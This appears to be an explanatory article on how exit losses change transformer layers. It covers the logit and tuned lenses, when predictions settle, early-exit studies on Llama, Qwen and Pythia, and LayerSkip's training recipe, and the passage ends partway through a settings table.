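# How training with intermediate exit losses changes transformer layers

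## Intermediate predictions and what it means for one to settle

A transformer is a neural network that passes its input through a stack of layers and makes a prediction after the last one. Usually, a loss function scores only this final prediction against the right answer, and the training algorithm adjusts every layer to improve the score. An exit loss also scores a prediction taken from an intermediate layer, so that the network learns to answer before the last layer. Engineers mostly do this to save time, since a model that can answer after 12 of its 32 layers can skip the other 20.

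Researchers who inspect ordinary language models often find the final answer some layers before the end. A model trained with exit losses can look like a clearer example of this, but whether it is depends on how the extra loss changed its layers.

### The running state and the output head

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token at every position. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer then computes a correction to that vector and adds it. In the notation of Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *LayerSkip*, a method for training models to exit early,

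$$x_{l+1} = x_l + f_l(x_l)$$

Here $x_l$ is the vector after $l$ layers, $x_0$ is the vector that enters the first layer, and $f_l$ is what the next layer computes. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately.

The plus sign matters most. A layer does not replace the vector, it adds to it, so the state after all $L$ layers is the starting vector plus every correction made along the way:

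$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} f_l(x_l)$$

This running vector is usually called the residual stream. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022), Geva, Caciularu and colleagues credit the picture of a stream that the layers process and update to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues.

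The output head turns the last state into a prediction. It consists of a normalisation step, which brings the state vector to a standard scale, and a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the matrix by the normalised vector gives one score per token (a logit), and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the vector has 4,096 entries, the stack has 32 layers and the vocabulary has 128,256 tokens. An image classifier has the same arrangement, with one row per image class instead of per token.

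The head can be applied to the state after layer 10 because the vector has the same length at every depth. But the result is meaningful only if a direction in the vector that favours "dog" after the last layer also favours "dog" after layer 10. This is plausible because each layer adds to the vector, so whatever it leaves alone passes to the next layer unchanged. Geva and colleagues add that, because the matrix is linear, the scores of a sum are the sum of the scores if we ignore normalisation, so each correction shifts the token scores directly.

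Ordinary training does not guarantee that the head will produce meaningful predictions from intermediate layers. A network could rotate its vector at every layer and undo the rotations at the end. It would compute the same function, but the head would produce gibberish at every layer except the last. Real transformers seem to do little of this. In *Tracing Representation Progression*, Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024) compared an image transformer's states across layers using two similarity measures, only one of which ignores rotations. They found that the two measures agreed closely, and they attribute this to the additive connections between layers.

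### Reading a prediction before the end

The logit lens, first used in 2020 on GPT-2, applies the output head directly to an intermediate state $x_l$. The model's real output is the head applied to the sum of $x_l$ and the corrections that later layers add. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023) describes the logit lens as setting those corrections to zero.

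Researchers can therefore use this operation to measure a full-sized model, while engineers can use it to build a smaller model from the first $l$ layers and the head. Elhoushi and colleagues point out that reading a layer this way is equivalent to exiting the model at that layer.

The logit lens replaces the missing layers' contribution with zero, which is a somewhat arbitrary choice. If the later layers add roughly the same vector to every state, the head has been trained on states that include it, and a state without it differs from those the head was trained on. Belrose and colleagues found the logit lens unreliable on several models. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction was often the input token in more than half the layers. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, it systematically favoured some tokens over others. In most layers, its distribution averaged over text differed from the final layer's by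 about 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, they found a difference of 0.0068 bits between the outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, a small and a large model from one family.

Their remedy is a trained probe, a small map fitted to read a prediction from an intermediate state while the model itself stays frozen. The tuned lens, as they call theirs, first applies a learned matrix and a learned offset to the state and then the model's own head:

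$$\text{TunedLens}_l(x_l) = \text{head}(A_l x_l + b_l)$$

Each layer has its own $A_l$ and $b_l$. Training starts from the identity, where the tuned lens and the logit lens coincide, and moves each layer's prediction towards the model's final probabilities. The target is the model's own output rather than the true next token, because training on the true token would reward the probe for learning things that the model never learned. The tuned lens's predictions were much closer to the final output than the logit lens's, and had far less of the systematic bias.

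### When a prediction has settled

Reading every layer in turn gives a sequence of top words, one per layer. Take a model with eight layers and suppose that at some position the head gives these:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top word | the | a | cat | dog | cat | dog | dog | dog |
| Same as final answer? | no | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
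| Settled? | no | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

"Dog" first becomes the top word at layer 4, but layer 5 goes back to "cat". The top word matches the final answer at every layer from 6 on, so the settling layer is 6.

Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, gives the definition in symbols. Writing $\hat v_k$ for the top word at layer $k$ and $L$ for the last layer,

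$$l^* = \min\{\, l : \hat v_k = \hat v_L \text{ for all } k \ge l \,\}$$

Every prediction has a settling layer under this definition, though it may be the last layer. Much of the literature uses the term "saturation" instead. Geva and colleagues used it for an update that moves the eventual answer to first place, where it stays until the end. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues, 2024) counts a saturation event only if it happens before the last layer, so a prediction that changes at the last layer has none.

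Reversals like the one at layer 5 also happen in real models. Elhoushi and colleagues examined the predictions at each layer of Llama 1 7B as it completed a Python function. At one position, the prediction was "range" as early as layer 7, changed somewhere between layers 22 and 26, and then returned to "range". Exiting when "range" first appeared would have given the right word by luck, but exiting at layer 24 might have given a wrong one.

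It is also impossible to identify the settling layer at the moment it occurs. In the example, a run of "dog" has just begun at layer 6, but one had also just begun at layer 4. Only layers 7 and 8 distinguish the two cases, and an early exit is meant to avoid running those layers. Practical systems have to guess from something available at the time, such as the top probability.

When a prediction settles also depends on the method used to read it. *Lexical Reference Frames* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which OLMo3-7B continues "A review of Boulter's performance in The" with "Guardian". The paper lists readings after every fourth layer of 32. The logit lens shows "Guardian" from layer 24 on, while the paper's own method shows it from layer 16. On average over all the positions tested in this model, the logit lens prediction had settled for the last 11 per cent of the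 layers, and the prediction from the paper's method for the last 81 per cent.

The gap is very large, but the two numbers measure different things. Gu and colleagues read a state by sending it through the model's own remaining layers, with some of the attention between positions replaced by an estimate. Their method therefore performs much of the remaining computation. If it replaced nothing, it would be the full model, and every prediction would count as settled from the start. Their result is good evidence that the state at layer 16, together with the earlier text, already largely determines the answer. It does not show that the state holds the answer in a form the output head can use, which an early exit requires. They also note that their method saves no computation. A settling layer means little unless we know which method was used to read the states, which is usually the output head.

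### Agreement, correctness and the work still to be done

Settling measures agreement with the model's own final prediction, which may be wrong. If the text in the example actually continues with "cat", the model settles at layer 6 on a wrong answer, though an exit at layer 3 or 5 would have been right. Agreement with the final layer is the right test for making a model faster without changing its output, so *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (2026) compares the scores at each exit with those at the last layer. To measure correctness instead, Jiang and colleagues use layer-wise accuracy, the share of examples on which the head picks the correct label when applied at a given layer.

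A prediction can settle early and still be wrong. For example, a model that predicts "the" for every input settles at layer 1 but is useless. A training method could also make predictions settle earlier by making the final answer worse, so that the last layers no longer improve on the middle ones. A claim that a method produces earlier settling is therefore hard to interpret without the accuracy at the last layer.

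Layers 7 and 8 in the example may still affect the prediction, because the definition of settling covers only which word ranks first. "Dog" might have a probability of 0.4 at layer 6 and 0.9 at layer 8. If "dog" is correct, the higher probability gives a lower ordinary training loss, which depends on the probability of the correct token. The lower-ranked words may also still be changing. Lioubashevski and colleagues followed the five highest-ranked tokens through GPT2-XL on text from news articles, at positions where the top token had settled within the first 85 per cent of the layers. The second token tended to settle after the first, the third after the second, and so on. They found a weaker version of this order in a copy of the network with random weights, so some of it comes from the architecture rather than from training.

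In a language model, later positions attend to the states of earlier ones at every layer. For example, the state at "dog" after layer 7 feeds the attention block of layer 8 at all the positions that follow. An update that doesn't change the prediction at "dog" may therefore still help to predict a word ten positions later. Readings taken at a single position can't show this effect.

### An ordinary model, a frozen backbone and an exit-trained model

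An ordinary model is trained only on the prediction made after its last layer. Training adjusts every layer for its effect on that final prediction, so any sensible prediction read from layer 10 is a by-product. Elhoushi and colleagues see two practical problems with such models: their heads have never learned to handle states from early layers, and nothing in their training encourages the layers to reach the answer early. How predictions settle in ordinary models has to be measured.

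The way to improve early predictions with the least compute is to train new exit heads and leave the rest of the model unchanged. *A Survey of Early Exit Deep Neural Networks in NLP* (2025) describes a two-stage procedure that first trains the backbone, meaning the layers without any exit heads, in the normal way, then freezes it and trains only the exits. Because the second stage doesn't change the backbone's weights, the state after layer 12 for any given input is the same vector before and after the exits are trained. Any improvement in the prediction at layer 12 therefore comes from the new head. The tuned lens works on the same principle, but its purpose is research rather than engineering.

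In an exit-trained model, the loss on a prediction at layer 12 reaches back through the head and changes the weights of the first 12 layers. Those layers are trained to produce both a good prediction at layer 12 and a useful state for layer 13. The later layers adapt to the changed inputs. Some researchers train the backbone and the exits together from the start (joint training), while others train the backbone alone first and then everything together (mixed training). Both methods let exit losses change the backbone, which is impossible when it is frozen, but how much they change it is an empirical question. *How to Train Your Multi-Exit Model?* (2024) offers some evidence that the change matters. It reports that models with a frozen backbone do worse when they must answer on a small compute budget, and attributes this to early layers that could not adapt.

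Comparing the frozen model with the exit-trained one is informative, but the result depends partly on the head used to read the intermediate states. When a simple head fails on a frozen state, the information may be missing, or it may be present in a form too complex for that head to decode. A very powerful head can succeed by doing the work of the skipped layers itself. When exit-trained models reuse the output head for every exit, as those of Elhoushi and colleagues and of Jiang and colleagues do, the head changes during training along with the layers, so a better prediction at layer 12 could come from either.

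Suppose an exit-trained model with 32 layers gives its final answer at layer 12 for most words. Transformers may generally have the answer by then, in which case the exit loss only trained the output head to decode it. Or an ordinary model may not have the answer at layer 12, and the exit loss made the early layers do what the late ones would otherwise have done. The exit-trained model would behave the same way in either case, so we cannot tell which is true by studying it alone. Belrose and colleagues likewise say that exit methods which alter training cannot be used to analyse models already trained without them.

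A model trained with intermediate exit losses can show that some setting of a transformer's weights produces early answers. To find out whether ordinary training also reaches such a setting, we need to compare it with a model of the same size, trained on the same data without those losses.

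## How predictions settle in models trained only on their final output

According to Belrose and colleagues' summary, the first logit lens readings of GPT-2, in 2020, showed the distributions from successive layers converging roughly monotonically to the final answer. In 2022, Geva and colleagues built predictors of when saturation had happened in GPT-2, so that the model could stop computing there. Readings from larger models have been less orderly.

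Elhoushi and colleagues had Llama 1 7B complete the first problem in HumanEval, a set of Python coding exercises. On average, a token needed 23.45 of the 32 layers, so even a perfect stopping rule that required no computation itself could have saved only about 26 per cent of the computation. The top words in the earliest layers were unrelated to the continuation. The model needed all 32 layers to produce the "for" that opens a loop, so the number of layers a token needed did not match how hard a programmer would find it.

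The average comes from a few lines of code that one model generated from one prompt, and it could easily be different for another exercise or for ordinary prose. It may also underestimate the layer at which predictions settle. The accompanying figure colours each token by the earliest layer that predicted it. If the average follows the same rule, "range" counts as needing only 7 layers, although later layers temporarily stopped predicting it.

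### Similarity to the last layer in newer models

*The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, by Rui Wei and colleagues (2026), is a much broader study. They tested Meta's Llama 2, 3 and 4, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Qwen3, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and two generations of Mamba, a state space model, not a transformer. Each model answered 100 prompts from each of four datasets: GPQA (graduate-level science), GSM8K (school mathematics), HumanEval and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects).

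At every layer they compared three things with their counterparts at the last layer: the hidden state, the token scores that the output head gives, and the list of the ten highest-ranked tokens. For hidden states the measure is cosine similarity,

$$S_l = \frac{h_l \cdot h_L}{\|h_l\|\,\|h_L\|}$$

where $h_l$ is the state after layer $l$. It equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. The same formula works for the token scores.

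In most models, the similarity between each layer's token scores and the final scores starts low and climbs gradually. It climbs earlier and more smoothly in Llama2-7B than in Llama-3-8B and the Qwen models, where it stays below moderate levels for most of the depth and rises sharply near the end. Qwen2-7B and GPT-OSS-20B are exceptions. In Qwen2-7B, the similarity is low or negative through most of the network, although the top ten tokens begin to overlap with the final top ten before the scores become similar. In GPT-OSS-20B, the scores resemble the final ones from early on, but closely ranked tokens keep swapping places at the edge of the top ten.

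To reduce each model to one number, Wei and colleagues define an early-exit adaptability score. It combines the similarity at a layer with the share of layers that an exit there would skip, $w_l = (L-l)/L$:

$$A_l = \tilde S_l^{\,\alpha}\, w_l^{\,1-\alpha}, \qquad \text{EAS} = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{l=1}^{L-1} A_l$$

Here $\tilde S_l$ is the similarity of the token scores, rescaled linearly to run from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ balances fidelity against speed. The product is large only for an early layer whose token scores are similar to the final layer's.

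The score can easily be mistaken for the share of computation saved. Suppose $\alpha$ is one half and the rescaling is $(S_l+1)/2$. A 32-layer model whose intermediate scores matched its final ones at every layer would then get only about 0.67, because even a perfect late exit skips few layers. A model whose intermediate scores bore no relation to the final ones would still get about 0.47. On those assumptions, most real models score near or below 0.47: Llama2-7B scores 0.52, Llama3-8B 0.46 and Qwen2-7B 0.36. Qwen2-7B's low score is consistent with its negative similarities.

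The "diminishing returns" in the paper's title best describe the Llama family, whose scores fall from 0.52 for Llama 2 to 0.46, 0.46, 0.45 and 0.44 for versions 3 to 3.3, then rise to 0.47 for Llama 4 Scout. The Qwen scores rise from 0.36 for Qwen2-7B to 0.41 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.51 for Qwen3-8B. GPT-OSS-20B, released in 2025, has the highest score of all at 0.59, above even the models tuned for early exit. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its weights, so its score counts against the paper's conclusion that dense transformers suit early exit better than mixture-of-experts models. That conclusion rests on comparing Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-30B-A3B. The finding that larger models usually score higher has more support, since it draws on several sizes within the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Llama 4 families.

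### An oracle that compares scores

Similarity is only a proxy for whether a model could stop early without harm, so Wei and colleagues also tested an oracle, a stopping rule that can look at the final answer before deciding where to stop. No practical system can do this. For each new token, the model runs at full depth and the output head computes scores from every layer. The oracle picks the earliest layer whose scores are similar enough to the final scores to meet a set threshold. That layer's top-scoring token is added to the text, even if the final layer would have chosen a different one. For each model and dataset, Wei and colleagues chose the threshold that skipped the most layers while lowering accuracy by no more than about five points.

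| Model | MMLU accuracy, full → early | MMLU layers skipped | GSM8K accuracy, full → early | GSM8K layers skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.41 → 0.38 | 4.69% | 0.21 → 0.17 | 2.13% |
| Llama3-8B | 0.54 → 0.52 | 0.18% | 0.37 → 0.33 | 0.04% |
| Llama4-Scout | 0.76 → 0.73 | 0.32% | 0.85 → 0.82 | 0.18% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.24 → 0.24 | 0.00% | 0.53 → 0.53 | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.41 → 0.39 | 0.10% | 0.54 → 0.51 | 0.62% |
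| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.74 → 0.69 | 7.26% | 0.61 → 0.57 | 4.48% |

In a 32-layer model such as Llama2-7B, a 4.69 per cent reduction means skipping an average of one and a half layers per token. For Llama3-8B, 0.18 per cent means skipping one layer about every seventeen tokens. The accuracies are coarse because, with 100 prompts, a loss of five points is only five questions. Qwen2-7B's 0.24 on MMLU is about what guessing among four options would give. But differences as large as the one between Llama 2 and Llama 3 are unlikely to come from a handful of questions.

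The results also depend on which signal is used to decide when to skip layers. On GSM8K with Qwen3-8B, a low threshold on score similarity skipped many layers and ruined the answers. Thresholds on hidden states or on the top-ten list preserved the answers but skipped almost no layers.

### The case for a natural capability

In *Early Exit Is a Natural Capability in Transformer-based Models*, Shan, Meng and colleagues (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about models trained without an exit loss. They ran the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2 on translation between ten language pairs, news summaries and questions about stories. For each token, they applied the output head to every layer and recorded the first layer whose top word matched the final layer's.

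The 7B model needed an average of 23.49 of its 32 layers for translation, 21.11 for summaries and 20.67 for questions. The 13B model needed 25.5, 24.29 and 23.47 of its 40 layers for the same tasks. An ideal early-exit rule would therefore skip between 27 and 41 per cent of the layers. The 7B translation average is nearly identical to the 23.45 layers in the single Llama 1 example.

The gap between this and the similarity oracle is widest where the tests are most alike. In Shan and colleagues' test on GSM8K, the 7B chat model averaged 20.56 layers, so an ideal rule would skip 36 per cent. Wei and colleagues report 2.13 per cent for a Llama 2 model of the same size on the same dataset, so a change of model generation cannot explain the difference.

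The stopping criterion can explain most of the difference between the oracle results. If every token runs at full depth and the oracle stops only where the top word already matches the final layer's, the text cannot change, so no accuracy is lost. Wei and colleagues' oracle instead compares scores for the entire vocabulary, tens of thousands of numbers, and two layers can have similar scores but different top words. A wrong word, such as one digit in a worked solution, becomes part of the input for everything after it. A similarity threshold high enough to keep wrong words out also rejects layers where the top word was right. Wei and colleagues call their result an upper bound on early exit, but it bounds only exits chosen by score similarity.

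Shan and colleagues' criterion takes the first layer whose prediction matches the final output and ignores any later reversal, so its average can't be higher than the average settling layer. When there are few possible answers, early layers can also match by chance. They extended the test to BERT and RoBERTa, two 12-layer models fine-tuned to classify sentences, and found that BERT first matches its final answer at layer 2.04 on average when judging whether two questions mean the same thing. Guessing at random between the two answers at each layer would produce a first match at about layer 2. Chance matches are much rarer in a translation model, which chooses from a full vocabulary, and in one with six layers the average was 4.92, which leaves few layers to skip.

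The paper's main claim, that at most 11.08 per cent of tokens need the last layer, is also inconsistent with its table. On summaries, 64.45 per cent of the 13B model's tokens could exit before the last layer, so the other 35.55 per cent needed it.

If a token stops at layer 10, it has no layer-20 state for later tokens to attend to. A common remedy is to copy its last state into the layers it skipped. Neither headline figure includes the effect of this copying, because every token runs through all the layers in both tests. When Shan and colleagues let the ordinary 7B model stop early and copy states, it translated a German sentence into mostly sound English, but wrote "K1&elo" instead of "K1" and added the stray word "inoculation" near the end. Each exit was supposed to match the last layer's choice, so the copied states presumably caused the errors.

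A usable system would also have to recognise when it can stop without seeing the final layer's output. The usual signals are a high top probability, low uncertainty across the whole distribution, or the same answer at several layers in a row. In BERT and RoBERTa without exit training, none of these signals appeared early enough to give a real speed-up, and in Llama 2 the speed-up was slight.

The fall from Llama 2 to Llama 3 under a single oracle suggests that model generation still matters when the criterion is held fixed. Newer models also settle late in tests that compare top-ranked tokens rather than whole score lists. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, studied Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters to find the first layer where the five highest-ranked tokens shared more than 30 per cent with the final five. Their "effective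 depth" is a threshold layer of this kind, regardless of the accuracy there. Sharing one or two of five tokens is a lenient test, yet the models passed it only after 86 to 97 per cent of their layers. This agrees with the late settling that Gu and colleagues saw in OLMo3-7B through the logit lens.

### How pretraining and tuning move the curve

Wei and colleagues tracked the 12-billion-parameter model from Pythia, an open family of language models, using checkpoints released from throughout its pretraining. At early checkpoints, a layer's similarity to the last layer rises almost linearly with depth. By the end, at step 143,000, the plot curves below a straight line, with a plateau of low similarity across the middle layers. The researchers conclude that training moves the critical decisions into the final layers, leaving less room for early exit.

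The observation seems sound, but it does not fully support the conclusion. Early in training the last layer's answer is poor, so if a middle layer's answer resembles it, that answer is poor too. Part of the resemblance may exist only because the layers in between do not yet do much. As training continues, the middle layer could become more accurate while becoming less similar to the last layer. Few developers publish their checkpoints, so Wei and colleagues studied one model family, which they caution gives a partial view.

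They also compared the base version of Qwen3-4B with its instruction-tuned version, which its developers trained further to follow requests. The tuned model's scores line up with the final ones at a later layer. They suggest that tuning for reasoning has a similar effect, but Hu and colleagues found little sign of it in Qwen2.5. On the top-five test, the base and instruction-tuned versions of the 14B and 32B models cross the threshold within one layer of each other. Versions trained on DeepSeek-R1's long written-out reasoning cross it within two layers of the models they came from. These measures could miss small shifts, however. Hu and colleagues describe them as somewhat unstable, and one reasoning model crosses a related threshold at layer 1 on a single dataset.

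### What the late layers still do

After the top predicted word settles, the remaining layers may still affect predictions later in the text. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, examined this mainly in Llama 3.1 70B, on ten problems from GSM8K. They skipped one layer at a time, passing its input on unchanged, at every position up to a randomly chosen one, and measured how much the other layers' contributions changed at later positions.

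Skipping a layer in the first half of the network strongly disturbed later positions, while skipping one in the second half had almost no effect on them, except for a few layers at the very top. Yet the second-half layers affected the current word's probabilities about as much as the earlier ones did. From about the middle of the network, the logit lens distribution also moves towards the final one, and their top-five lists begin to overlap. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mostly refines the current prediction and builds little that later words use.

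Exiting past the middle could do harm even where skipping a single layer does not, because an exit removes every layer above it at once. In the damaged German translation, several exits were also at layers 0, 1 and 5 of the 32, well inside the first half, on which later positions depend.

Csordás and colleagues found no sign that harder problems need more layers, either in competition mathematics problems grouped by difficulty or in questions that chain together more facts, with 20 examples at each level. Hu and colleagues likewise found little difference between everyday sentence completion, school mathematics and olympiad-style problems. The number of layers does vary by token, and a token that may be easy for a reader, such as a comma, can be among the last to settle. In Shan and colleagues' translations, the prediction first matched the final word at layer 19.8 on average for nouns, 25.7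 for determiners such as "the" and 26.8 for punctuation. The first piece of a split word needed more layers than the pieces that completed it.

The training task may partly explain this. Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on mathematics problems, some on the question and the answer, others on the answer alone. The models trained only on the answer used more of their layers on it. The researchers suggest that trying to predict the unpredictable wording of questions takes up capacity that could go into calculation. All the models trained from scratch also used more depth for later steps of a calculation, which a fine-tuned Llama mostly did not. The researchers looked at only four examples, but the results are some evidence that, even without an exit loss, how a model spreads its work over depth depends on what the model is trained to predict.

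### Reading the same layers with a trained probe

Most of these readings rely on the model's own output head, and replacing it changes the results. In an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gives no sensible prediction before layer 21, while the tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues does. Across the Pythia family and the larger GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens has lower perplexity (the exponential of the ordinary training loss, so lower is better) than the logit lens at every depth. Its predictions also tend to improve smoothly from layer to layer, with a smaller late jump than the output head produces.

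Part of the reason is that the form of the states changes with depth. Belrose and colleagues compared how the entries of the state vector vary together at different layers of Pythia 12B. The pattern drifted steadily with the distance between layers and often changed sharply at the last layer. An output head fitted to the last layer can therefore produce a poor prediction from a middle layer that contains a usable one. Wei and colleagues' plateau of low similarity comes from the same model. This change of form may explain some of the plateau, and the middle layers may have lost less of the answer than the low similarity suggests.

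The tuned lens has only a single matrix and offset per layer, so it can do little of the missing layers' computation itself. Belrose and colleagues also ran a causal test of whether it uses the same features as those layers. In Pythia 410M, they found the directions in the layer-18 state on which the lens relied most, erased them one at a time and ran the rest of the model. The directions that mattered most to the lens tended to matter most to the model's own output, with a rank correlation of 0.89, which indicates that the lens was using features that the later layers also use.

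The method used to read the layers can reverse a conclusion about which inputs settle early. For multiple-choice questions, Belrose and colleagues compared the layer at which Pythia 12B's answer settled with the training step after which its answer no longer changed. With the tuned lens, the two correlated positively on all 11 tasks they list, from 0.16 to 0.66, so questions that took longer to learn also tended to settle deeper. With the logit lens, the correlation was negative on two of the tasks. On one of these, which asks whether two questions are duplicates, it was −0.34, compared with 0.59 for the tuned lens. The tuned lens results complicate the finding that harder problems use no more depth. Csordás and colleagues and Hu and colleagues averaged over groups of problems and read the layers in other ways, so they could have missed a difference between individual questions.

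Belrose and colleagues show that reading intermediate layers through the output head can make an ordinary model's predictions appear to settle later than they do. Their models date from 2023 or earlier, so we can't tell from their results how much of the late settling in Llama 3 or Qwen would disappear with a probe. Lower perplexity at layer 12 also doesn't mean that the top word has settled there.

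Middle layers are sometimes more accurate than the last layer. Belrose and colleagues gave three models a sentence-comparison task with wrongly labelled examples in the prompt. When they used the tuned lens to decode each layer's predictions, accuracy peaked at an early layer and then fell to chance by the end, as the predictions shifted toward the wrong labels.

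## How exit losses enter training and why they should change the layers

Losses on intermediate layers are older than the transformer, and researchers first added them to improve the final prediction, not to stop early. The training signal starts at the final loss and passes back through every layer, and in the deep image networks of the early 2010s it could become very weak on the way. *Deeply-Supervised Nets* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2015) attached a classifier to each hidden layer and added its loss to the final one, so that each layer also received a signal from nearby. These classifiers were only a training aid, and each one's loss dropped out of the sum once it fell below a set threshold.

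Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2015) similarly added two auxiliary classifiers at intermediate layers of GoogLeNet, the image network they introduced in *Going Deeper with Convolutions*. They weighted each classifier's loss by 0.3 and discarded both classifiers after training. In *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2016), Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues reported that such classifiers made little difference until late in training, when they raised the final accuracy slightly. They concluded that, contrary to what people had assumed, the classifiers probably weren't helping the early layers learn faster.

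Elhoushi and colleagues trace early exit to convolutional image networks of 2016 and 2017, whose designers kept the extra classifiers and used them to stop early. *Depth-Adaptive Transformer* (Elbayad, Gu and colleagues, 2020) applied early exit to a translation model and gave each decoder layer its own head. Large language models posed a practical problem because developers often split their layers across several processors, which puts the exits on different processors. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024) solved this in *EE-LLM* for models of any size that ordinary training can handle. The largest early-exit language model they knew of at the time had 13 billion parameters.

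### One loss per exit

Chen and colleagues write the usual training objective as a weighted sum:

$$\mathcal L = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\mathcal L_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of exits, including the last layer, and $w_i$ is a weight the developer chooses. $\mathcal L_i$ is the ordinary loss on the prediction from exit $i$. For a language model, this is the negative log of the probability that the exit gives to the correct next token. If every weight except the last is zero, the formula describes ordinary training.

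The developer also decides where to put the exits and what each head contains. The smallest private head in EE-LLM is an output matrix with an optional normalisation step. Larger ones can include a feed-forward block or even a complete transformer layer. Even an output matrix alone is large, with about 525 million entries in Llama 3.1 8B. Adding a private matrix after each of the first 31 layers would add about 16 billion parameters, twice the size of the model. A shared head adds no parameters, but the same matrix must then turn the states at every exit into predictions.

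*How to Train Your Multi-Exit Model?* divides training into phases, which the regimes combine in different ways:

| Phase | Loss | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Last layer only | Backbone and output head |
| 2 | Weighted sum over all exits | Backbone and all heads |
| 3 | Weighted sum over all exits | Exit heads only |

Frozen-backbone training runs phases 1 and 3, joint training phase 2 alone, and mixed training phases 1 and 2. According to *How to Train Your Multi-Exit Model?*, joint training is the most common choice.

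The loss weights matter much less when the backbone is frozen. If each exit has a private head, the losses share no trainable parameters, so training can minimise each one separately whatever $w_i$ is. In phase 2, all the losses act on the same backbone, so a change that improves one exit's prediction can make another's worse.

Not every intermediate loss makes early exit easier. In *LEAP*, Kapadia, Mishra and colleagues examined distillation, which trains a small student network to imitate a larger teacher. They argue that a loss that aligns the student's intermediate states with the teacher's suppresses the convergence between layers that some early-exit rules rely on.

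### LayerSkip's recipe

LayerSkip combines an exit loss with layer dropout, which skips whole layers at random during training. The paper applies this method to new models (joint training) and to already trained ones such as Llama 2 (mixed training). All exits share the model's output head.

The first step decides which layers to skip. For each training sample, layer $l$ either runs as usual or leaves the state unchanged:

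$$x_{l+1} = x_l + M(p_{l,t})\,f_l(x_l), \qquad p_{l,t} = S(t)\,D(l)\,p_{max}$$

$M(p)$ is 0 with probability $p$ and 1 otherwise. The skipping probability at training step $t$ depends on the highest rate $p_{max}$, a factor for the layer and a factor for the time. The layer factor is

$$D(l) = e^{\,l\ln 2/(L-1)} - 1 = 2^{\,l/(L-1)} - 1$$

Layers are numbered from 0, so $D$ rises from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last. Elhoushi and colleagues call this curve exponential, though it is nearly linear over this range. With 32 layers and $p_{max} = 0.1$, training never skips the first layer, skips a middle one about 4 per cent of the time and skips the last one 10 per cent of the time. A sample skips 1.4 layers on average. For models that have already completed pretraining, $S(t)$ is always 1. For new models, $S(t)$ rises from 0 to 1 over the training steps, along the same curve that $D$ follows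 over layers, so training begins with no skipping.

The second step applies the output head $g$ to the state after every active exit layer and adds up the losses:

$$J = \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} \tilde e(t,l)\, J_{CE}\big(g(x_{l+1}),\,Y\big)$$

$J_{CE}$ is the ordinary loss and $Y$ is the correct text. The weights $\tilde e(t,l)$ come from a fixed scale for each layer,

$$e(l) = \begin{cases} e_{scale}\sum_{i=0}^{l} i & \text{if } l < L-1\\[4pt] L-1+e_{scale}\sum_{i=0}^{L-2} i & \text{if } l = L-1\end{cases}$$

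and a switch $C(t,l)$, which is 1 if the exit is active at step $t$ and 0 if it is not. The last part of this step divides each active scale by their sum so that the weights always add up to 1:

$$\tilde e(t,l) = \frac{C(t,l)\,e(l)}{\sum_{i=0}^{L-1} C(t,i)\,e(i)}$$

The scales grow roughly with the square of the depth. Elhoushi and colleagues justify this by saying that later layers have an easier task.

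In a model with 32 layers and $e_{scale} = 0.2$, the formula reduces to $0.1\,l(l+1)$ for every layer but the last. The exit after 12 layers ($l = 11$) has a scale of 13.2, and the exit after 31 layers has a scale of 93. The scales of all the exits before the last one add up to 992. The last layer has a scale of $31 + 0.2 \times 465 = 124$. If every exit is active, the scales total 1,116, so the last layer's loss gets one ninth of the total weight, or about 11 per cent.

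The last layer's share changes little over the range of $e_{scale}$ that LayerSkip uses, falling from 13.5 per cent at $e_{scale} = 0.1$ to 9.1 per cent at 1.0. This is because $e_{scale}$ multiplies both the earlier layers' scales and most of the last layer's. Giving the last layer 42 per cent with every exit active would require lowering $e_{scale}$ to 0.01.

### Switching exits on and off

The switch has a much larger effect. Elhoushi and colleagues found that applying the exit loss to every layer at every step slowed training and made the last layer less accurate, so they tried two schedules for $C(t,l)$.

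The rotational curriculum activates every $R$-th exit and shifts the pattern by one layer at each step, so each exit is active once every $R$ steps. The gradual curriculum starts from the last layer and activates one more exit every $T/2L$ steps, where $T$ is the length of training, so all exits are active from about halfway through. In the example above, the last layer's share of the loss under this curriculum would start at 100 per cent, fall to 57 per cent when the second exit was activated and to 19 per cent with eight exits active, and end at 11 per cent.

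Their runs used these settings:

| Run | Layers | $p_{max}$ | $e_{scale}$ | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, further pretraining | 32 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Rotational, $R=8$ |
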